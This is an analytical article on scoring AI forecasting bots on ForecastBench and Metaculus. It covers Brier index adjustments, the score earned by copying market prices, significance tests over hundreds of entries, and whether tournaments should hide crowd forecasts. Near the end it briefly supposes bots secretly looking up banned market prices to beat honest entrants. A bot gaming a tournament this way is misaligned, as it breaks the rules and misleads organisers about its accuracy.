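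The institute calculates the overall score by averaging the adjusted Brier scores for market and dataset questions, then converting the result to an index. In April 2026 the superforecasters had indices of 80.3 on market questions and 63.9 on dataset questions. These correspond to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.130, whose average of 0.085 converts to the 70.9 shown on the leaderboard. Averaging the two indices directly, an easy mistake, would give 72.1.

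Taking the square root also means that the Brier Index isn't strictly proper for a single question, because it reduces to $100(1 - |f - y|)$, the straight-line rule that rewards exaggerated forecasts. Kučinskas and colleagues had first written that the index was strictly proper, and they corrected this in an addendum after readers pointed out the error. The distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows. With ten independent questions, each with a true chance of 70%, the forecast that maximises the expected index is already very close to 70%, and ForecastBench scores entries on hundreds of questions. The square root doesn't change rankings, because the institute takes it after averaging.

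Skipping questions can affect an entry's score more than any of the factors above. An entry must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the organisers enter a forecast of 50% for each question it skips. A forecast of 50% has an average gap of about 0.173, so skipping one question in twenty adds roughly 0.009 to the score. Copying a ten-day-old price on every question adds slightly less.

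### Why the two leaderboards measure difficulty differently

The institute has run two leaderboards that include market questions. On the tournament leaderboard, entrants receive the freeze value and can use search, other tools and any amount of engineering. The baseline leaderboard is for plain language models without tools or a market forecast.

The due-date price is a suitable measure of question difficulty for tournament entries, which have access to recent news, but not for plain models without that access. If a ceasefire collapses the day before forecasts are due, the price moves to 5% and its error becomes tiny. The question then counts as easy, even though it was nearly impossible for a model without information about the collapse.

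On the baseline leaderboard, the institute therefore estimates difficulty from the entrants' own scores. It uses a two-way fixed-effects model, a regression that splits each Brier score into a part for the forecaster, a part for the question and a remainder:

$$b_{fi} = \mu + \alpha_f + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{fi}$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is high if everyone did badly on question $i$, and $\alpha_f$ is the forecaster's score after allowing for that. Suppose model A scores 0.05 on question 1 and 0.30 on question 2, while model B scores 0.25 on question 2 and 0.20 on question 3. A has the better raw average, 0.175 against 0.225. But only A answered question 1 and only B answered question 3, so their scores there might only reflect how hard those questions were. The regression therefore compares them on question 2, where B did better by 0.05, and ranks B first.

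With thousands of questions there are many such overlaps, but every estimate still depends on who else took part. Dominus compared the institute's files on five consecutive days in August. All 2,987 difficulty estimates for the baseline leaderboard's market questions changed. None of the tournament leaderboard's estimates for market questions changed, because the price's error is fixed once a question resolves. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard. It will still need the regression for dataset questions, which have no price.

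### When subtracting the price changes a ranking

If all the bots answer the same $N$ questions, subtracting the price has no effect on their order. Bot $f$'s average gap is

$$\bar g_f = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_{fi} - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m_i-y_i)^2$$

and the last term doesn't depend on the bot. Every entry moves by the same amount. A bot that copied the price well and came third on raw Brier scores still comes third, though everyone can now see whether third place was better than the price.

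*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, confirms this on 25 ForecastBench rounds. Within each round, the rankings by gap and by Brier score were identical. The preprint also shows that subtracting the price's error before applying the two-way regression doesn't change the results, even when bots answer different questions. That error depends only on the question, so the regression absorbs it into $\gamma_i$.

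Subtracting the price's score changes the order if bots answer different questions and nothing else corrects for difficulty. For example, the superforecasters' raw Brier score of 0.0830 is worse than the price's average of 0.0769 across the benchmark, but on their own 57 questions the price scored 0.1003, which makes their gap −0.0173. A ranking by raw score would have placed them lower because their questions were hard.

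According to Dominus, the institute tested the adjustment in simulations where it knew each forecaster's true skill. Rankings by adjusted score correlated with the true ranking at 0.91, compared with 0.81 for Metaculus's peer score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score.

The adjustment is fair only if a forecaster's gap to the price doesn't depend on how hard the questions are, and for most entries it does. Dominus found that when the price's Brier score is higher by 0.10, the average entry's is higher by only 0.067. This is partly automatic, because a confident price that turns out wrong has a very large error, and any less confident bot gains on it. But the pattern was similar when questions were sorted by price, without looking at outcomes. The average gap was 0.035 better when the price was close to 50% than when it was furthest from 50%, so an average bot would benefit from a set of uncertain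 questions. Among the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market, the difference was only 0.013, and correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would move their gap from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

### What copying earns

A bot that submits the due-date price has a gap of exactly zero on every question, so its index depends only on the constant:

$$100\left(1-\sqrt{0.0769}\right) = 72.3$$

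Copying the freeze value does a little worse, because that price is ten days older. Its average gap is 0.0076, so the copying score is

$$100\left(1-\sqrt{0.0769+0.0076}\right) = 70.9$$

These are the August 2026 figures for market questions, next to the two entries that attracted most attention that summer:

| Forecast | Average gap to the due-date price | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system of 10 May 2026 | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
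| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Due-date price, copied | 0 | 72.3 |
| Freeze value, copied | +0.0076 | 70.9 |
| Always 50% | +0.1731 | 50.0 |

A bot can earn an index of 70.9 with one line of code that copies the frozen price, although that score looks like most of the way from guessing to perfection. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points higher than that, and Cassi's system 5.7 points higher. The institute chose to subtract the whole of the price's error so that a forecaster could rank above the market only by outperforming it. Its scoring rule therefore already implies a score for copying the price, but the leaderboard doesn't display it. Dominus recommends adding it.

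Dominus calls the 72.3 unreachable by copying because nobody received the due-date price. This is true for a model that sees only its prompt, but a bot with web access can look up the live price when it submits, and it should score very close to 72.3 if it does so on the due date. For tournament entries, the range between 70.9 and 72.3 is therefore best read as the scores a bot can get by copying, depending on how fresh the copied price is.

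### The test of 527 entries

Dominus then tested whether each entry beat or trailed the market by more than luck would explain. The analysis covers 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions and leaves out forecasts that the organisers had filled in. For each entry, Dominus drew 2,000 random resamples of its questions and recalculated the average gap each time. The middle 95% of those averages form a confidence interval.

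With 527 tests, some entries will look significant by chance, so Dominus applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. It requires the $k$-th smallest p-value to be below $0.05k/527$. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

Only 437 entries had an interval entirely on the losing side, so the uncorrected count is oddly lower than the corrected one. This is probably because the two counts use different cutoffs. The 95% interval allows a 2.5% error in each direction, whereas the correction, applied to one direction at a time, allows a p-value of up to 4.2% when 442 entries qualify.

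The correction is much stricter for beating the price, because so few entries have low p-values in that direction. To count as significant on its own, the best entry would need a p-value below 0.0001. Cassi's system had 0.004, the superforecasters 0.017 and the next entry 0.035. So "none significantly better" means that no entry passed the test after correction for 527 entries, though some may still be better than the price.

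Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters deserve an uncorrected test, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the beginning. It is less so for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute named Cassi's system in July because it had come out ahead on market questions, and Dominus tested it in August on much of the same data. Suppose the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market all had no advantage and made independent errors. The chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.004 is then

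$$1-(1-0.004)^{90} \approx 30\%$$

Cassi's result is promising, but questions that resolve after the July announcement would be a much better test of it.

Dominus writes that 442 entries scored worse than the price they were shown, but the test compares them with the newer due-date price, which is a stricter standard. A bot that exactly copied the price in its prompt would have an average gap of +0.0076 and, by a rough estimate, would come out significantly worse than the market after about 400 resolved questions. Some entries have answered over 3,000. The 442 could therefore include bots that matched the price they were shown, or even improved on it slightly.

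In the published indexes, 239 of the 273 entries on the August leaderboard scored no better than the due-date price, and 204 of those scored no better than the freeze value, the older price given in the prompt. The other 35 beat the freeze value but not the due-date price. These counts make no allowance for luck, but they suggest that about three quarters of the entries would have done at least as well by copying the price in their prompt.

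The few good results are more impressive because they were measured against the stricter price. Cassi's lead would grow from 0.022 to about 0.030 against the freeze value, if that value lost as much accuracy with age on Cassi's questions as it did on the others.

A comparison on shared questions supports the same conclusion. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* compared four systems with the market on its autumn 2025 questions. On all 200, its own system was 2.3 index points ahead of the market and an earlier Cassi system was about half a point ahead. The other two systems had each answered only 100 of the questions. On those, xAI's Grok 4.20 was 1.9 points behind the market and Lightning Rod Labs' Foresight-32B was 0.6 behind. None of these differences was statistically significant, because 200 questions are too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

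A bot that scores worse than the price may still have information the price doesn't reflect. Vaticinus Research tested for this by measuring how much adding a model's forecast to the price improves predictions of the outcome. For frontier models, the average log score improved by about 0.001, or a tenth of a point on Metaculus's head-to-head scale, and this gain did not grow between 2024 and 2026. For superforecasters, the gain was about 0.09, or nine points, though only in the July 2024 round. The preprint appears to use the freeze value as its price. The superforecasters had more than a week of news from after the freeze, and most of the models had no web access, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from news rather than judgment.

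### Why the superforecasters' index fell

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 on 9 April 2026 to 75.6 on 10 August, though they made no forecasts in between and the price's error on their questions didn't change. The only change in their record was one more question that resolved in July.

What changed was the constant. $C$ is an average over all resolved market questions, and it rose by 37% in those four months, from about 0.056 to 0.077, because the newly resolved questions were ones on which the market had done worse. Dominus does not explain why. Questions that resolve within weeks may simply be easier than those that take months, in which case the average would rise as the slower ones came in. With the superforecasters' gap fixed at −0.0173, the two indexes are

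$$100\left(1-\sqrt{0.0561-0.0173}\right)=80.3 \qquad 100\left(1-\sqrt{0.0769-0.0173}\right)=75.6$$

Dominus inferred the April constant by working backwards from the published index. The method seems reliable, since it gives 0.0768 for August, close to the 0.0769 in the institute's own file.

| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant $C$ | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
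| Due-date price, copied | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Leading Cassi system | 75.8 | 76.6 |

The leading Cassi system in August was newer than the April one and much better, although its published index was only 0.8 points higher. If the April system had kept the same gap to the price, the August constant would have given it an index of about 71.8, so Cassi's real gain was closer to five points. That gain took Cassi from just below the due-date price to well above it. Someone who read only the headlines would think that Cassi had barely improved and that the superforecasters had collapsed.

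The constant also distorts percentages. In April, Good Judgment converted the two market scores back to Brier scores, 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI, and wrote that the AI's error rate was about 50% larger. But 0.039 is an adjusted score, and the superforecasters' actual Brier score was 0.0830. With August's constant, the same two records would become 0.060 and 0.079, and the AI's error would be only a third larger. The difference is about 0.02 with either constant, so that is the figure to quote.

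### Checks for reading a leaderboard

To interpret a bot's score, readers need to know which price the organiser used and when it recorded that price. On ForecastBench, the choice between the freeze value and the due-date price makes a 1.3-point difference to the score of a bot that copies the price, which is more than the one-point lead of Cassi's system over the superforecasters. If the scale includes a constant like $C$, two scores should be compared only if they come from the same day. ForecastBench's downloadable history uses the same column names for Brier scores before 4 March 2026 and indexes from then on, so the two are easy to confuse.

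The score also depends on which questions it covers. Epoch AI's chart of ForecastBench results shows the overall score by default, and half of that score comes from dataset questions, which have no crowd forecast to copy. The Forecasting Research Institute's preliminary leaderboard uses only dataset questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, and some commentators took this as a sign of parity. Good Judgment reported in April that three of the four had since dropped below the superforecasters as more questions resolved.

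The number of resolved questions is often in small print, and it can differ greatly between the two sides of a comparison. The superforecasters' overall score gives the set of 57 market questions the same weight as the set of 521 dataset questions. In April, the 95% interval for their market score ran from 76.3 to 85.8, so its lower end matched the score for copying the due-date price.

Finally, readers can work out where a bot that copied the price would rank. They need only the prices and outcomes for the questions that the bots answered. In April, a bot that copied the due-date price would have beaten every AI system on ForecastBench's market questions. In August it would have come 35th out of 274, counting itself as an extra entrant, and a bot that copied the freeze value would have come 70th. An organiser can spare readers this calculation by entering a bot that submits the price it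 receives and listing it with the others.

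## Measuring what a bot loses when the crowd is hidden

The copying score measures how accurate the crowd's forecast is by itself. A bot that has done its own research may gain much less from seeing that forecast, because it already has some of the same information. Measuring the gain requires the same bot to forecast the same question twice, once without the crowd's forecast (the blind forecast) and once with it (the sighted forecast).

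### The average squared change

Let $f_0$ be the blind forecast, $f_1$ the sighted forecast and $y$ the outcome. The average improvement in the Brier score is

$$E\big[(f_0-y)^2\big]-E\big[(f_1-y)^2\big]=E\big[(f_1-f_0)^2\big]+2E\big[(f_1-f_0)(y-f_1)\big]$$

The last term is zero if the sighted forecast is calibrated, meaning here that events happen as often as it predicts, whatever the blind forecast was. The expected gain is then the average squared difference between the two forecasts. The same rule gives the loss from using a stale price, with the old price in place of the blind forecast.

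Suppose a bot forecasts 50% without seeing the crowd's forecast, and would move to 80% or 20%, with equal probability, if it saw it. Its Brier score is 0.25 without the crowd's forecast, and its expected score with it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Seeing the crowd's forecast therefore improves its expected score by 0.09, the square of the 30-point move. With log scores, the same move gains about 19 points on Metaculus's head-to-head scale.

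Because the gain grows with the square of the change in forecast, a few large changes matter more than many small ones. A bot that moves its forecast 30 points on one question in ten and leaves the rest unchanged gains 0.009 on average. A bot that moves three points on every question changes its forecasts by the same total amount but gains only 0.0009. Hiding the crowd therefore hurts a bot's score most on the few questions where it has missed something important.

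The shortcut fails if the bot uses the crowd badly. Suppose the bot in the example still moves to 80% or 20%, but the events happen 65% and 35% of the time. Its sighted score is then 0.25, the same as its blind score. It moved in the right direction but twice as far as it should have, and any larger move would have made its score worse than if it had stayed blind. The size of the change is therefore a good measure of the benefit only if the bot is calibrated. Otherwise, the organiser has to wait for outcomes.

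Some of the measured gain may also have nothing to do with the crowd's information. Alur and colleagues found that language models tend to hedge, for example by forecasting 60% when the evidence supports 85%. If such a model moves to 85% after seeing a crowd forecast of 85%, its expected score improves by 0.0625. But a statistical correction that pushes its forecasts away from 50% could have produced much of that gain without the crowd's forecast. In early tests of Kimi K2.5, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found that such a correction added 1.48 points to the Brier Index without the crowd's forecast and 0.72 with it.

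### Running the same bot twice

The natural way to measure this loss is to run one bot twice on the same questions, with the crowd's forecast in the prompt for only one run, and compare the two scores on each question. Using different questions for each run would add a lot of noise. Across 12 configurations and 400 questions, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* attributes 62% of the variation in scores to the questions and less than 3% to the forecasting method. Most of the rest comes from randomness in the models and from methods that suit some questions better than others.

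The sighted and blind versions of the bot also need to make the same number of forecasts per question. On one ForecastBench question set, Alur and colleagues got a Brier score of 0.1182 from single forecasts and 0.1140 from the average of ten. An organiser who averaged ten sighted forecasts but made only one blind forecast per question would overstate the crowd's benefit by about 0.004, a large error when the effect for a good bot may be only 0.01.

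The result also depends on how easily the blind version can find the crowd's forecast through search. If it finds the market price in a news article, the comparison understates the loss from hiding that forecast.

### Models without news

ForecastBench's organisers have run their own baseline models with and without the freeze value in the prompt from the beginning. Dominus recounts that in the original paper, the top models all had the crowd's forecast on market questions, and the best model without it was less accurate.

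The 2024 models didn't use the market price well. On the 76 market questions that Alur and colleagues later reused, the original study's best overall model scored 0.109 with the price in its prompt, worse than the price's own score of 0.096. Another model matched the price on these questions but did worse on the full benchmark.

Dominus's analysis of later rounds covers 2,916 matched pairs from 30 runs. Adding the freeze value improved 29 of the runs, with a median improvement of 15.7 Brier Index points. The median score was 51.5 without the freeze value and 68.1 with it. These medians differ by 16.6 points rather than 15.7 because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences.

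The sighted models still scored below the 70.9 they would have scored by copying the freeze value. Seeing the price improved their Brier score from about 0.235 to 0.102, but copying it would have brought the score to about 0.085, so their adjustments to the price reduced accuracy on balance.

The blind models scored 51.5, little better than answering 50% to everything. The experiment therefore shows how much seeing the price helps a forecaster with almost no useful information of its own, unlike a typical tournament bot. ForecastBench's baseline models have no search or other tools, so the price gives them recent news as well as the crowd's judgment.

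A bot that has read the news can gain much less from seeing the crowd's forecast, as a case described by Alur and colleagues illustrates. A market asked whether xAI would release Grok 4 before the end of 2025. On 27 June, Elon Musk announced that the release would come just after 4 July, and the price jumped to between 95% and 99%. Suppose a model without news would have forecast 60%, and a bot that had read the announcement 93%. If the market price was 97% and that was the correct forecast, seeing the price would improve the model's expected score by 0.137 and the bot's by 0.0016.

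So 15.7 points is a poor estimate of how much a bot with web access loses when organisers hide the community prediction. Measuring that loss requires an experiment with a bot that can search.

### Search and prices together

Alur and colleagues ran such an experiment for their AIA Forecaster report, published in November 2025. They tested their system on the 76 market questions, with and without search and with and without the market price. When the price was meant to be hidden, they blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets.

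| Brier score | Price hidden | Price shown | Gain from the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 | 0.013 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.010 |
| Gain from search | 0.031 | 0.028 | |

The version with search had a better Brier score than the market price's 0.096, even without seeing the price. Seeing it lowered the version's score by another 0.010, which is an improvement because lower Brier scores are better. If the forecasts were calibrated, this means that seeing the price typically changed them by about ten percentage points. On the Brier Index, where higher is better, the version improved from 70.8 to 72.6.

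Even the version without search gained only 0.013, a tenth of what ForecastBench's baseline models gained. It was probably missing much less news. The questions date from July 2024, and OpenAI's o3, the strongest plain model in the study, had training data up to the end of May 2024. Its blind score of 0.116 was already far better than guessing, whereas the system without search did worse than guessing in the live test of August 2025. Hiding the crowd forecast hurts an old model far more than a recent one, even if their judgment is equally good.

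Alur and colleagues conclude that access to prices greatly reduces the benefit of search, because prices already summarise the news. They note that adding the price to a version with neither price nor search closes 42% of the gap to the version with search alone. But this shows only that a price can partly replace search. In their table, search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it, which suggests that a bot benefits from having both.

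None of these small differences is very certain. If the price typically moved the searching version's forecasts by ten points, the margin of error on its average gain over 76 questions would be roughly 0.012, so the 0.010 gain could be luck. Alur and colleagues may also have scored some of the questions against a later market price instead of a final outcome, as ForecastBench's 2024 rules allowed. In August 2026, Dominus counted only 57 resolved market questions from that round, and some of the 76 have resolution dates as late as 2050. If the market was wrong in 2024 and still wrong at the time of scoring, a bot would have gained by copying the mistaken price.

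Access to market prices also matters to the report's claim that the AIA Forecaster matches superforecasters. On these questions, the superforecasters scored 0.074, almost the same as the system's 0.075 with market prices and much better than its 0.085 without them. The superforecasters could see market prices too, so the comparison with the system that had them is fair. But the near-tie doesn't show that the system would match superforecasters on questions where neither can see a market price.

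### Mixing in the price afterwards

An organiser can also estimate the loss without running a sighted version, by mixing the blind forecasts with the price after the bot has submitted them. The mixture that Alur and colleagues fitted on 322 resolved markets, about one third system and two thirds price, can be used this way. The questions were harder than ForecastBench's and came from busy markets in politics, economics and technology, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded and at least a week of trading. The team forecast each market as of five dates.

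The system alone did slightly better than o3, with a Brier score of 0.126 against 0.132, and mixing in the price lowered its score to 0.106. The crowd's forecast therefore improved the system's score by about 0.020, twice as much as on the ForecastBench questions.

The fitted weights also give an estimate of how far the system's forecasts were from the price. For the best mixture of the two, the bot's gain equals the squared weight on the price times the average squared gap between the forecasts:

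$$0.020 \approx 0.67^2 \times E\big[(f-m)^2\big]$$

This implies a typical gap of about 21 percentage points, close to the 23 points in the live test, where the price was hidden. A system using the price would be unlikely to land so far from it, so these forecasts were probably made without seeing it.

A fixed mixture may understate how much a very good bot could gain from seeing the market price. The mixture always gives the price the same weight, whereas a good forecaster with important information that traders have missed would rely on the price less. But an actual bot could also gain less than the mixture does, since the ForecastBench models that saw the market price did worse than the price itself.

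The same analysis on the 76 ForecastBench questions is harder to interpret. The best mixture gave the AIA Forecaster a weight of 0.87, and mixing made its score slightly worse, from 0.075 to 0.079. Alur and colleagues took this to mean that the market had no information to add. However, the 0.075 score came from the version that had already seen the market price. If they used that version's forecasts in the mixture, the market had little left to add because the forecasts already took its price into account.

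### Switching the crowd off

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes BLF, a search agent that updates a probability, a list of evidence on both sides and a list of open questions after each search. It can take up to ten steps, and its final forecast combines five separate attempts. For market questions, BLF normally receives ForecastBench's freeze value as a starting point, but this input can be switched off.

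The April 2026 version of the study compared the two settings on 200 market questions and 200 dataset questions.

| Brier Index | Crowd hidden | Crowd shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market questions | 77.1 | 84.2 | +7.1 (significant) |
| Dataset questions | 61.8 | 62.0 | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Overall | 69.4 | 73.1 | +3.7 (significant) |

Dataset questions have no crowd forecast, so the switch should not affect scores on them. The change of only 0.2 suggests that nothing else important differed between the runs. Because scores on dataset questions barely changed, the overall loss is only about half the loss on market questions.

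When the crowd forecast was hidden, BLF's score fell from 2.7 points above the score for copying the crowd, which was 81.5, to 4.4 points below it. An organiser who ran only one version would therefore conclude that BLF was better than the crowd if it was the sighted version and worse if it was the blind one, although 200 questions are too few to establish the sighted version's lead.

On the Brier scale, BLF lost about 0.027, more than the AIA Forecaster lost in either of its tests but far less than the 0.13 lost by ForecastBench's baseline models. BLF's true loss may be larger because it has a tool that retrieves up to 60 days of price history for Polymarket and Manifold questions, which make up 170 of the 200 market questions. If that tool stayed on when the crowd's forecast was hidden, the agent could still look up the price. The tool brought little benefit in the study, perhaps because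 the models had trouble interpreting the data, so the effect may have been small.

BLF was also answering old questions, with date filters on its searches. Any later news that got past the filters would have helped the blind version more, since it had less information to start with. That would again have made the loss from hiding the crowd look smaller.

### How much the bot can find for itself

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* also compares the full agent with the same language model answering directly, without search or notes. The gains on market questions, in Brier Index points, were much larger when the crowd was hidden:

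| Model | Agent's gain, crowd hidden | Agent's gain, crowd shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.3 | +2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +11.9 | +3.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +9.7 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | −0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | +5.8 | +0.7 |

The agent was significantly better than the plain model in four of the five cases when the crowd was hidden, but only for Gemini 3 Flash when the crowd was shown. A plain model that can see the crowd's price gets much of the benefit of research without doing any, so showing the price in a test can make a good research system look barely better than the plain model.

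The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind the on/off test, can be combined with that test to estimate what the crowd was worth to the plain model. The agent gained 7.1 points from seeing the crowd, and its lead over the plain model shrank from 11.3 to 2.4. The plain model must therefore have gained about

$$7.1 + 11.3 - 2.4 = 16.0$$

points. This is very close to Dominus's median of 15.7, which comes from other runs and a different set of questions. The match may be partly coincidence, especially since the 7.1 and the other two figures come from different versions of the study. But it suggests that a model without tools loses about 16 points when the crowd is hidden, and that a good searching agent can recover more than half of that by itself.

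These results disagree with the AIA Forecaster's, where search helped almost as much with the price as without it. One possible reason is that the AIA Forecaster's questions came soon after its model's training data ended. Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data ended in January 2025, but its questions date from that autumn, and a price can add a lot of information about events missing from training data nine months out of date. The AIA comparison also had only 76 questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate overlap between the information from search and the information in the price.

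Hiding the crowd made much less difference to the benefit of keeping notes. The full Gemini 3.1 Pro agent beat a version that searched but kept no notes by 5.3 points with the crowd hidden and by 4.9 points with it shown. In a separate test without notes, all three models scored between 78.9 and 80.4 with the price in their prompts. Copying the price would have scored 81.5, so their forecasts were worse than the price even though their searches had given them more information.

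### When hiding helps the group

So far this section has considered the loss to a single bot. Organisers also pool forecasts, as Metaculus does with its bot team, and the pooled forecast can improve when the bots can't see each other's forecasts.

Suppose two people estimate a company's earnings, each with an independent error whose average square is 1. If neither sees the other's estimate, the average of the two has a squared error of 0.5. Now let the second person see the first estimate and submit the midpoint between it and their own. The second person's squared error falls from 1 to 0.5, but the group's average now gives the first estimate a weight of three quarters:

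$$\left(\tfrac34\right)^2+\left(\tfrac14\right)^2=0.625$$

The second person has become more accurate and the group less accurate, because the first person's error now counts more heavily in the average.

Da and Huang found this pattern on Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings, in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2019). Users who looked at more public information, including other people's forecasts, gave less weight to what they knew themselves. Their forecasts became more accurate, but the site's consensus became less accurate. Since users choose what to look at, Da and Huang also ran experiments with Estimize that restricted the information for randomly selected users and stocks. The consensus was more accurate when people forecast independently.

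Hiding the crowd's forecast would probably help bots less than people, because many bots run on the same few language models and make similar mistakes even when they can't copy the crowd. If the two errors in the example had a correlation of 0.8, the average of two blind estimates would have a squared error of 0.9, and letting the second forecaster see the first estimate would raise it only to 0.925.

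## Deciding whether bots should see the crowd

Hiding the crowd's forecast usually makes a bot less accurate. Whether that is a flaw in a tournament depends on what the organiser wants to find out. Someone with a question that no market covers wants to know how well a bot judges alone. A trading firm can already read the market price, so it wants to know how much a bot would add to that price. Someone who just wants the best available forecast wants to know how accurate a bot is when it can search, read prices and use anything else it finds.

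The design depends on what the organiser wants to measure. To test how a bot judges alone, the organiser hides the crowd's forecast and keeps the bot from finding it elsewhere. To measure what a bot adds, the organiser shows every bot the same recent market price and scores only how much each bot improves on it. To test ordinary use, the organiser places no restrictions on the bots and chooses a mix of questions like the one users would ask, including many without a market. Copying the market price is then a legitimate way to be accurate, though it doesn't improve on that price.

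### How the winner can change

Suppose that whether a factory opens on time depends equally on its builders and its regulator. Each is favourable or unfavourable with equal probability, independently of the other. The chance of a Yes is 90% if both are favourable, 50% if only one is, and 10% if neither is:

$$q = 0.5 + 0.2x_1 + 0.2x_2$$

Here $x_1$ (the builders) and $x_2$ (the regulator) are +1 if favourable and −1 if not. The crowd knows about the builders but not the regulator, so it forecasts 70% or 30% depending on $x_1$. Bot A has the same information as the crowd. Bot B has no information about the builders but gets the value of $x_2$ on half of these questions. Both bots make the best forecast their information allows.

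A forecaster who knows neither factor answers 50% and has a Brier score of 0.25. Knowing one factor lowers the expected score by $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and knowing it half the time lowers it by 0.02.

| Expected Brier score | Crowd hidden | Crowd shown |
|---|---|---|
| Bot A | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Bot B | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Bot A wins if the organiser hides the crowd's forecast. If the organiser shows it, bot B wins, because B can combine the forecast with its own information about the regulator, while A gains no new information.

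More generally, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the shares of questions on which a bot knows each factor. Then

$$\text{hidden} = 0.25 - 0.04(a_1 + a_2) \qquad \text{shown} = 0.21 - 0.04a_2$$

A bot's score reflects everything it knows when the crowd forecast is hidden, but only what it knows beyond the crowd when the forecast is shown. In ordinary use, which bot is better depends on the share $h$ of questions that have a crowd forecast. Bot A scores 0.21 and bot B scores $0.23 - 0.04h$, where lower is better, so B is the better choice only if more than half of the questions have a crowd forecast.

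A bot can also be as accurate as the crowd and still learn a lot from it. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research, suggests in discussing how to tune bots to match the crowd that the community prediction now offers the best bots little signal, because they have become competitive with it. That is fair for that purpose, but a bot that always had the information about the regulator and never the information about the builders would score 0.21, the same as the crowd, and would improve to 0.17 by seeing the crowd's forecast.

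Rankings seem to change less among the leading bots than this example might suggest. Cassi's system led ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard in July 2026, with prices available, and a Cassi bot came sixth of 173 in Metaculus's spring bot tournament. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that one agent was leading Metaculus's summer bot tournament at the time of writing and was ahead of the median superforecaster on ForecastBench. Good research probably helps under either design. These examples may overstate how stable the rankings are, though, because companies tend to publicise bots that do well everywhere and some of Metaculus's entrants may have looked up outside prices. Reversals are more likely among weaker entries that depend heavily on the price they receive.

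### Questions without a crowd

Many of the questions people want to ask a bot have no crowd forecast. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an earlier post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, and Alexander asked FutureSearch's bot how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The bot gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, for $8. A bot from Preseen, another AI forecasting company, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave a range of 5 to 10%.

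The agreement is encouraging, but nobody can check these answers for years. Until then, the best guide to how far to trust them is bots' performance without a crowd on questions that resolve sooner. Alur and colleagues similarly warn that access to prices can mask differences in ability, especially if readers extrapolate to subjects without prices. In the factory example, someone who chose B for its better sighted score and then used it without a crowd would get 0.23 instead of A's 0.21.

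Another case is conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. Alexander explains that prediction markets have been slow to offer these, partly because they must refund everyone if the condition isn't met and partly because few customers want them. AI forecasting companies already answer such questions.

A good blind score on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional questions either. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AIs then did significantly worse on them. The institute is now using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. There is also unlikely to be a market on the outcome, so the organisers have no crowd forecast to hide.

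### What a ban on prices costs

A bot would be a poor product if it ignored an active prediction market on the question its user asked. Using a market price well also takes skill. When the ForecastBench models adjusted the prices in their prompts, the resulting forecasts were less accurate than the prices themselves. A tournament that hides the crowd's predictions can't measure this skill, and its prizes give builders no reason to develop it.

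A ban can lead builders to make bots that are worse in ordinary use. If a news article quotes betting odds, the bot has to ignore the odds, but a cautious builder might make it discard the whole article, including facts the rules allow. A ban the organiser can't enforce also rewards cheating. In the factory example, B improves from 0.23 to 0.19 by secretly looking up the price, which is enough to beat an honest A. An organiser who can't control what bots read may do better to allow prices and score bots on how much they improve on them.

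A ban on using the crowd's forecast applies to every entrant, and a proper scoring rule still rewards the best use of all the other evidence, so the complaint that a ban rewards ignoring good evidence is only partly right. But readers will be misled if they treat a score earned without the crowd's forecast as an estimate of a bot's accuracy in use, because it will usually understate that accuracy.

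A narrower ban would avoid some of these drawbacks. The organiser could forbid crowd forecasts of the tournament's own question and near-duplicates of it, but allow share prices and interest-rate futures, which a bot could also use to answer a company's private question.

### ForecastBench's choice

ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard mixes two of the aims. Entrants may enhance their models with anything they like, but on market questions the organisers score them by how much they improve on the market price. The Forecasting Research Institute intends the leaderboard to capture the frontier of AI forecasting. A ban on prices would be hard to reconcile with that intention and the open rules, and hard to enforce on bots that run on computers the organisers don't control.

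In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues wrote that "the real story on market questions" was on the baseline leaderboard, where plain models forecast without prices or tools. Scores on those questions also improved faster there, by 0.036 Brier points a year compared with 0.015 on the tournament leaderboard. This may be partly because, as in the factory example, a model that learns more of the information already reflected in the market price improves its score when it can't see the price but not when it can.

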